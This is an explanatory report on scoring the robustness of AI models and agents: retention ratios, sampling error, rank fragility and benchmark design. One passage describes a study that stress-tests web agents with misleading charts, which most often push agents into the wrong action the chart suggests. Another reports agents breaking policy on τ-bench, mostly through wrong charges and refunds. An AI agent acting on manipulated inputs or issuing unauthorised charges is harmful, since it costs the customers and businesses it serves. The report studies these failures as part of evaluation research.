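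Some researchers treat the denominator as exact. Franz found that this makes intervals too narrow whenever the denominator has a larger relative error than the numerator, as it does for every model in the table. Treating the denominator as exact would halve AVA-VLA's standard error to about 0.5 points.

A better fix is to run more unstressed episodes. Doubling the stressed episodes to 26,400 would lower AVA-VLA's standard error only from 0.96 to 0.91 points, but 600 more unstressed episodes would lower it to 0.62. If the evaluators had kept the total at 13,400 episodes per model but used about 2,500 of them for the unstressed test, the standard error would have been about 0.56 points.

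### Episodes that share tasks

These calculations treat the episodes as independent, but they all come from the same 40 tasks. A model that can't put a moka pot on a stove will probably fail that task with several seeds. The true error is therefore larger when the scores are used to estimate how the models would do on other household tasks. If the five seeds of each task always gave the same result, the 200 unstressed episodes would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, and AVA-VLA's relative error would rise from 1.6% to 3.6%. The 13,200 stressed episodes also repeat those 40 tasks, 330 times each.

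The remedy is to draw whole tasks in the bootstrap, each with all its stressed and unstressed episodes. This needs results for every episode, not just the overall rates. Chen and colleagues give no standard errors, but they mention episode-level uncertainty estimates as a possible extension.

Sampling error is much larger in small agent benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench five times without stress, 130 attempts in total. They also tested five rewordings of each task. If the unstressed attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds in 62% of them, the leaderboard average, has a relative standard error of 6.9% in its success rate. For an agent with the average ratio of 0.91 on the rewording test, the standard error of the ratio would be about 0.09, nearly ten times that of AVA-VLA. Capping the ratio at 1 also turns some of this noise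 into a downward bias. Using the same tasks in both runs probably removes part of the error, but measuring how much would require a paired bootstrap over tasks.

The error bars in that study show one standard error in each direction. Such bars contain the true value only about two thirds of the time, and a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide.

### Tasks solved in a single run

Random variation between runs also lowers conditional ratios, which count only the tasks a model solved unstressed. Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of solving each of 100 tasks on every run. It solves about 80 in the first run. If the evaluator reruns the test unchanged, the model solves about 64 of those 80, so it seems to have kept only 80% of its performance. It also solves about 16 of the 20 tasks it failed before, but the conditional ratio ignores them. The ordinary retention ratio is about 80/80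 = 1, as it should be.

How large this false loss is depends on how consistent the model is. If $p_t$ is its probability of solving task $t$, the expected share of solved tasks that it solves again is

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

A model that always solves 80 tasks and never solves the other 20 gets a share of 1. Both models have a success rate of 80%, and neither has undergone a stress test.

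In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 13 web agents 140 tasks, such as choosing which region to prioritise, once with an honest chart and once with a misleading one. On average, the agents failed 48.9% of the tasks with the misleading chart that they had solved with the honest one. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the charts, but each agent tried each version only once, so some of the failures could be due to chance variation between runs.

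Claude Haiku 4.5's rank among the 13 agents depends on which ratio is used. The agent solved 85 tasks with honest charts and 63 with misleading ones, but only 48 with both. The misleading charts can hardly have helped with the other 15, so many of those successes are probably due to chance. The ordinary retention ratio includes them and is the highest of any agent, at 63/85 = 0.74. Without them, the conditional ratio is 48/85 = 0.56, which ranks third.

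Counting only the tasks an agent originally solved leaves out any gains on the others. To defend against misleading charts, Li and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5.4 general guidance on checking charts. On the misleading versions, its successes rose from 57 to 60. It solved 20 tasks it had failed before and failed 17 it had solved. Someone who looked only at the 57 original successes would conclude that the guidance had made the agent fail 30% of them.

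Still, chance can't explain most of the damage in the main experiment. The average success rate fell from 77.4% to 43.2%, and that comparison involves no selection. In 89% of the failures on previously solved tasks, the agent chose the wrong action the chart suggested. Each task had two wrong actions, so random mistakes would have matched it about half the time.

A second unstressed run controls for this problem. The evaluator selects the tasks the model solved in the first run, then measures the shares of them it solves in the second run and under stress. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the ratio attributable to the stress is 60/80 = 0.75. This control measures how much results vary when nothing changes, unlike the zero-stress control described earlier, which checks for side effects of the stress code. The evaluator can also average the two unstressed runs when calculating the ordinary ratio,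 which makes the shared denominator less noisy.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, measured how much decisions varied between restarts of a model that decides whether to answer a request, ask for more information, use a tool, pass the case to a person or refuse. They restarted the model several times and gave it the same 2,800 requests each time. When it reasoned before deciding, an average of 3.00% of its decisions changed between two restarts. When it chose an action without reasoning, only 0.29% changed. Accuracy was about the same, at 93.5% and 94.1%. A stress test that seemed to break 3% of the reasoning model's correct decisions might therefore have had no effect.

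Han and colleagues also point out that the ten possible pairs of five restarts overlap, so they should not be treated as ten independent measurements. They therefore report the range over pairs, 2.54% to 3.36%, instead of a confidence interval.

The control is still necessary when deliberate randomness is removed. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which determines how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could, but their agents still often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. Possible causes are rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers.

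### Recomputing the ranking

More episodes reduce sampling error, but they don't settle which measure or which tests to use. An evaluator can find out how much these choices matter by recalculating the ranking in several ways:

1. Count failures instead of successes.
2. Subtract the stressed result from the unstressed one instead of dividing.
3. Change the weights, for example by giving each domain the same weight.
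4. Leave out each stress test in turn.

None of this requires a new experiment. The next table gives the ranks of the LIBERO-MOR models, using the failure multipliers, differences and domain averages from earlier sections. The fifth column covers 22 rankings by retention ratio, each with one perturbation left out:

| Model | Retention ratio | Failure multiplier | Difference | Domains equal | One test left out | Best rank | Worst rank |
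|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| TBD-VLA | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 | 5 |
| CogACT | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5–6 | 2 | 6 |
| AVA-VLA | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5–7 | 5 | 7 |
| UniVLA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6–7 | 1 | 7 |

GR00T-N1.7 is always fourth. Nearly all the large changes in rank, including the moves of π0.5 and UniVLA between first and last place, come from the failure multiplier. Without that column, the top four models are always the same, and π0.5 is always first. Whether the score uses successes or failures therefore affects these rankings far more than the weights or the inclusion of any one test.

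Leaving out a single test can reverse the order of two models with close scores. CogACT overtakes TBD-VLA without noise in the gripper position readings, AVA-VLA overtakes OpenVLA-OFT without the vaguely worded instructions, and UniVLA overtakes AVA-VLA without motion blur. The gaps between these models are also too small to distinguish from sampling error.

A range of ranks covers only the choices the evaluator tried, and it is not a confidence interval. For example, the table doesn't include a suite of the image tests alone, where π0.5 ranks only fourth.

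### The fragility rate

Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied a similar check to ten public leaderboards. Many papers call a model "state of the art" because it has the best average score, and Oh argues that readers take this to mean more. The paper compares leading models in pairs and asks whether the one with the better average passes three tests:

- Effect size: the average difference between the two models must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of their differences across tasks.
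- Win rate: the model must do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Breakdown point: it must take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to cost the model its lead, even if the most favourable tasks go first.

The fragility rate is the share of pairs in which the leading model fails at least one test. It ranged from 39% to 75% and was above half on six of the ten leaderboards. These are four of them:

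| Leaderboard | Fails effect size (%) | Fails win rate (%) | Fails breakdown point (%) | Fragility rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| TabArena (yes/no predictions from data tables) | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasts, absolute error) | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasts, squared error) | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

The last two rows cover the same models and datasets. Squaring the errors gives more weight to a few datasets with very large errors, and this alone raises the fragility rate by 13 points.

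The same tests apply to LIBERO-MOR's results, with retention ratios as scores and the 22 perturbations as tasks. π0.5 beats TBD-VLA on 17 of the 22, so it passes on win rate. But its average lead is only 0.15 standard deviations, and that lead disappears if the evaluator removes two perturbations (missing position readings and vaguely worded instructions), so its first place is fragile by this standard. π0.5's lead over OpenVLA-OFT passes all three tests.

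Oh also argues that longer benchmarks won't solve the problem, because the rates on HELM MMLU were nearly the same with 7 subjects as with all 57. The tests' design partly explains this result, because they measure how much two models' strengths vary from task to task. Adding tasks doesn't reduce that variation, though it does reduce the sampling error of the average. A fragile lead can therefore be real, because one model may be reliably better on average but worse on many tasks. Oh leaves open whether a failed test reflects weak evidence or a varied benchmark.

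The thresholds are also conventions. The breakdown point is a hard test for close pairs, since it removes the tasks that favour the leader most. The fragility rate is best read as a warning about how much a claim of general superiority leaves out. The paper therefore advises authors to write that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and to print win rates and effect sizes next to the average.

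### What evaluators report

Benchmarks differ in how much of this submitters must report. Michaelis and colleagues require each submission to their object detection benchmark to include clean performance, mean performance under corruption, and the ratio of the second to the first. Any two of these determine the third, so reporting all three requires no extra evaluation. They rank submissions by mean performance under corruption, so noise in the ratio's denominator, clean performance, does not affect the ranking.

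Chen and colleagues recommend four steps for examining LIBERO-MOR results. The first is to look at the two success rates, and the second is to look at the ratio between them. The third is to look at the results by domain and perturbation before deciding what to fix. The fourth is to check the results by severity, which separates failures that begin at the mildest setting from those that grow as the stress gets stronger. These steps suit a developer who wants to improve a model, while the three numbers of Michaelis and colleagues are enough for a leaderboard.

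Neither list includes a standard error or a repeated run. For software agents, Rabanser and colleagues do call for benchmarks that run identical tasks several times as well as under changed conditions. They also want evaluators to repeat the tests at regular intervals, because the tools and data an agent relies on change. Readers of existing tables can estimate the sampling error themselves if the paper gives both success rates and the number of episodes behind each. The number of unstressed episodes matters more because it is usually much smaller.

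## What the score says about reliability in use

A robot that keeps 62% of its normal success rate under stress can succeed less often in use than one that keeps 52%, because success in use also depends on how often stress occurs and how well each robot performs without it.

### From a ratio to a success rate

Let $q$ be the share of cases in use that involve stress. Suppose the stresses occur in the same proportions as in the suite, and all other cases resemble the unstressed test. A model with unstressed success rate $B$ and retention ratio $R$ then has a success rate of $BR$ in the stressed cases. Its overall success rate is

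$$(1-q)\,B + q\,BR = B\,(1 - q + qR)$$

In LIBERO-MOR, CogACT has a retention ratio of 0.62 and AVA-VLA one of 0.52, but AVA-VLA's unstressed success rate is a point higher. The formula gives these success rates in use:

| Share of episodes with stress | AVA-VLA (%) | CogACT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| 5% | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| 50% | 72.3 | 76.2 |
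| 100% | 49.7 | 58.3 |

AVA-VLA succeeds more often as long as stress affects fewer than about 10% of episodes. Setting the two success rates equal gives the exact break-even share. With $B_1$ and $S_1$ as AVA-VLA's unstressed and stressed success rates, and $B_2$ and $S_2$ as CogACT's, it is

$$q^* = \frac{B_1 - B_2}{(B_1 - B_2) + (S_2 - S_1)} = \frac{1.00}{1.00 + 8.66} \approx 0.10$$

The result is imprecise because it depends on AVA-VLA's lead without stress, where it succeeded in 190 of 200 episodes and CogACT in 188. If the true lead were zero, CogACT would be the better choice at any level of stress, and if it were three percentage points, the break-even share would be 26%.

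The better choice depends on the amount of stress in only one other of the 21 possible pairs of models. GR00T-N1.7 succeeds more often than CogACT until stress affects about half of all episodes. In the remaining 19 pairs, one model does at least as well as the other both with and without stress, so a buyer doesn't need to know $q$. The retention ratio can still rank such a pair in the wrong order. OpenVLA-OFT has a slightly higher ratio than AVA-VLA, but AVA-VLA succeeds more often both with and without stress.

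### When the stresses in use differ from the suite

Chen and colleagues point out that their overall score describes one specified mixture of tests. A site with frequent communication delays needs a different profile from one with poor visibility. If the owner knows how common each stress is, the individual ratios can replace the average. With $q_k$ as the share of cases affected by stress $k$ and $R_k$ as the model's ratio on it, the success rate in use becomes

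$$B\left(1 - \sum_k q_k\,(1 - R_k)\right)$$

Suppose the only stress on a household robot is that people sometimes add irrelevant clauses to their instructions. OpenVLA-OFT almost always fails on such instructions, while UniVLA succeeds on 52%. If one instruction in ten has irrelevant clauses, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 83% of all instructions and UniVLA on 76%. If more than about 21% of instructions have them, UniVLA is the better choice, even though it has the lowest overall retention ratio of the seven models.

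Estimating $q$ also requires deciding what counts as stress. LIBERO-MOR treats light JPEG compression as a stress test, and it lowers π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74.5%. A robot that always compresses its camera images this way is under stress even in ordinary use, so the 97% describes conditions it never meets.

The formula also has no term for two stresses at once, such as a delayed command and a blurred image. Chen and colleagues list combined stresses and tests on real robots as possible extensions of LIBERO-MOR.

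### Gains that cancel losses

A retention ratio of 1 means that the number of successes hasn't changed, but the successes may come from different tasks. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks without stress. Under stress, it fails 20 of those 70 and solves 20 of the 30 it failed before. It still solves 70 tasks, so its ratio is 1, although the outcome changed on 40 tasks.

The ratio is accurate for someone who sends the agent a stream of new tasks, since 70% of them succeed with or without stress. But an office with 100 fixed routines might assign the agent the 70 it can do and leave the other 30 to staff. Under stress, only 50 of the 70 automated routines work. The agent also succeeds at 20 of the other 30 under stress, but this doesn't help the office because staff already do them.

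The study of web agents and misleading charts by Li and colleagues contains a pair of agents with very different patterns of gains and losses over its 140 tasks:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with honest charts | 122 | 85 |
| Solved with misleading charts | 63 | 63 |
| Solved with both | 63 | 48 |
| Lost | 59 | 37 |
| Gained | 0 | 15 |
| Retention ratio | 0.52 | 0.74 |

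The two agents solved the same number of tasks with misleading charts, but Opus 4.7 solved far more with honest ones. Haiku 4.5 has the higher ratio because it solved fewer tasks with honest charts, and because the tasks it solved only with misleading charts offset some of those it lost. Li and colleagues use the share of all tasks solved with both charts as their main measure. On that measure, Opus 4.7 scores 45.0% and Haiku 4.5 scores 34.3%. It suits an owner who needs an agent to solve the same tasks with either chart.

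Gains and losses can also offset each other when the charts are honest. With these charts, Li and colleagues' guidance on checking charts raised the GPT-5.4 agent's successes from 112 to 116, the net result of ten gains and six losses.

### Robust but inconsistent agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness and consistency separately for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

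Their robustness score is the mean of three capped retention ratios:

- For the fault ratio, they made tools time out, return errors or reject the agent's login, with a fixed probability of 20%.
- For the environment ratio, they changed date formats, reordered data fields and renamed parts of the tools.
- For the prompt ratio, they had a language model write five rewordings of each task.

Most models score close to the ceiling on the first two ratios, but their scores differ much more when requests are reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures but have trouble with a differently phrased request. They caution that their changes to the environment cover only some of those that agents meet in practice, so a ratio near 1 may reflect an easy test.

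Averaging the three ratios makes differences in the prompt ratio look small. If two agents both have fault and environment ratios of 1 but have prompt ratios of 0.70 and 0.85, their robustness scores are 0.90 and 0.95. The scores differ by only five points, but a company whose customers all phrase their requests differently would care about the 15-point difference in the prompt ratio.

Consistency is low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of the $T$ tasks five times without stress and recorded the share of successful runs, $\hat p_t$, for each. Their outcome consistency is

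$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

A task's consistency is 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time can therefore differ in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks has a consistency of 1, while one with a 70% chance on every task would average about 0.33 over five runs. If stress affects neither agent, both have a retention ratio of 1.

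A high robustness score therefore doesn't mean that an agent will behave consistently from one run to the next. Larger models are generally more robust in this study, but smaller ones are often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

The overall reliability score combines robustness, consistency and predictability with equal weights. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

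How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reviews its output, but unacceptable in customer service, where the refunds it issues take effect immediately.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues also measured safety but left it out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would hardly lose any points in an average. They treat safety as a separate constraint, so good results elsewhere can't offset a decline in it.

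The safety score has the same weakness in a milder form. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent with one severe violation per 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four minor ones. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, either agent would lose only 0.0025 from that score.

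The number of violations at each severity is more informative, and Rabanser and colleagues report it for τ-bench. The most common violations are wrong charges and refunds. The newest models in the study break the rules much less often than the older ones, and severe violations are rare. However, a language model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes.

### Sensor failures and the worst case

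MuViS-C, the sensor benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, covers nine datasets from six fields, including air quality, batteries, heart rate and motor racing. Brandt and colleagues tested six architectures, including two ensembles of decision trees (XGBoost and CatBoost), a convolutional network (ModernTCN) and a Transformer (TST). They also trained three versions of the Transformer to withstand failures. TST-PGD was trained on adversarial examples, TST-ISensD was trained on data with randomly missing sensors, and TST-F2F was trained to reconstruct faulty signals.

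The next table summarises the nine datasets with geometric means. In the first and third columns, 1 would mean the lowest error on every dataset. The middle column is rPC, the factor by which a model's own error grows when sensors fail:

| Model | Error, working sensors | rPC | Error, failing sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 1.03 | 2.11 | 1.40 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| CatBoost | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
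| TST | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| XGBoost | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| TST-F2F | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| TST-ISensD | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| TST-PGD | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.89 | 1.40 | 1.71 |

ModernTCN is the most accurate model when the sensors work, but it has the worst rPC. The decision trees do well when sensors fail, without any special training. PatchTSMixer has a better rPC than the plain Transformer, but a higher error both when the sensors work and when they fail.

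Training can even improve the ratio while making a model worse. TST-ISensD has a lower rPC than the plain Transformer (1.48 against 1.72), but its error is about 10% higher with failing sensors and about 27% higher with working ones. The ratio improved only because its denominator, the error with working sensors, grew faster than its numerator.

That training helps in a different system, where a detector identifies a faulty sensor and replaces its signal with the average from the training data. TST-ISensD then has the lowest overall error of the nine models, and its error rises by only 3%, compared with 72% for the plain Transformer. An engineer with such a detector should choose a different model from an engineer without one, and the main rPC would not help with that choice.

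The best model also depends on the dataset. For heart rate, ModernTCN's error rises from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, which gives it the worst rPC of the nine models on that dataset, but 5.3 is still far below the runner-up's 9.7. For tyre temperature, ModernTCN's error rises from 2.4 to 11.4 degrees, from the lowest of the nine to the highest, while XGBoost's rises only from 3.7 to 4.4. If errors average over time, then by the break-even formula, XGBoost is the better choice once sensors fail more than about 17% of the time.

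Comparing rPC between datasets is also risky because a model that has learned little from its sensors loses little accuracy when they fail. When all sensors work, a trivial predictor that always answers with the training average has only about 1.3 times XGBoost's error for a simulated chemical plant, but 9.5 times its error for a battery's state of charge. When sensors fail, XGBoost's error rises by less than 1% for the plant and more than doubles for the battery. The battery model still adds far more information, since its average error is then 23% of the trivial predictor's, compared with 77% for the plant model.

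Brandt and colleagues report a worst-case measure alongside their averages. By this measure, all nine models became no better than the trivial predictor at some severity on at least one dataset, and seven did so on every dataset. TST-F2F stayed better than the trivial predictor at every severity tested on the battery and racing datasets, but on the heart rate and chemical plant datasets it was no better even at the lowest severity tested, 5% of the maximum.

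A failure can be serious even at low severity. One of the ten failures freezes a sensor at a constant value, and severity determines only how far that value is from the sensor's average, so all the information from the sensor is lost even at 5%. The differences between models on the worst-case measure are also not statistically significant, so the measure is more useful as a warning to look up which sensor and failure caused the problem than as a way to rank models.

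### Does robustness follow from accuracy?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* comes close to arguing that accurate models are automatically robust. If they were, buyers could skip most of these tests. The February 2026 study tested nine openly available language models on six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset, each in 24 versions, with paraphrases, random strings, different worked examples and other changes that keep the meaning. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers agreed.

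Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in the share of robust questions. The study concludes that a model becomes robust once it masters a task, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness. The study also cites an independent benchmark of ten table-reading datasets, where the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported almost the opposite for their 13 web agents. An agent's accuracy with honest charts had a correlation of −0.07 with the share of its solved tasks that it still solved with misleading charts.

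Much of the conflict arises because Li and colleagues' measure divides by accuracy and the February study's does not. Suppose that on every dataset, rewording makes a model get wrong 15% of the questions it had answered correctly. Where its original accuracy was 40%, it still answers 34% of all questions correctly, and where it was 95%, it still answers 81% correctly. Accuracy predicts that share perfectly, even though the retention ratio is 0.85 on every dataset.

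Li and colleagues' data show the effect directly. If we replace their conditional ratio with the share of all tasks that an agent solved with both charts, the correlation with accuracy rises from −0.07 to 0.56, even though the agents and their answers are the same. Rabanser and colleagues, who also divide by accuracy, found no systematic relationship between their robustness ratios and the difficulty of GAIA's tasks.

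Even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The February study compares tasks of very different difficulty, while Li and colleagues compare agents on one set of tasks. Within a single dataset, accuracy can be a poor guide to consistency in the February study too. Two versions of gpt-oss differ by one point of accuracy on yes/no questions, but the larger gives consistent answers to 78% of them and the smaller to 56%. Someone choosing a model for a particular job has to compare models on the same tasks.

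The stresses also differ. A paraphrase leaves the evidence intact, whereas a misleading chart pushes the agent towards a specific wrong answer. The February study excludes strong attacks, changes of meaning and tool use from its conclusions, so those conclusions don't cover misleading charts. The result for web agents is also weak evidence that there is no relationship, because with only 13 agents, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

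The February study compares its models with a random baseline that treats the 24 answers to a question as independent. Under that assumption, a model with 96% accuracy would get all 24 versions right for only 38% of the questions. On film reviews, the models did much better than this: they were 95 to 97% accurate and answered 81 to 94% of the questions consistently. But a model can beat this baseline simply because some questions are harder than others and its errors cluster on them. For a buyer, the more useful result is that 6 to 19% of the questions still got different answers depending on the version, even on a task the models do well.

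### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models for such lapses. The benchmark has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four close variants, with tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered between 96 and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also scored whole families in two ways. If one success in four attempts was enough, the five models solved every family. If all four attempts had to succeed, they solved 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5 to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

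A model that has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt, independently of the others, gets four out of four right 89% of the time, which is close to the measured average. The top models' errors therefore seem to be scattered over many families rather than confined to a few that they can't solve. The same model would get through 20 such steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

A retention ratio does not show how often users will see errors when they rephrase a request. If a model answers 97% of the original prompts and 97% of the variants correctly, its ratio is 1. But if errors are independent, a user who phrases each request in four ways will still see at least one error for about one request in nine.

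Kelly and colleagues chose their starting prompts partly because a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The remaining weakness is mostly in visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols.
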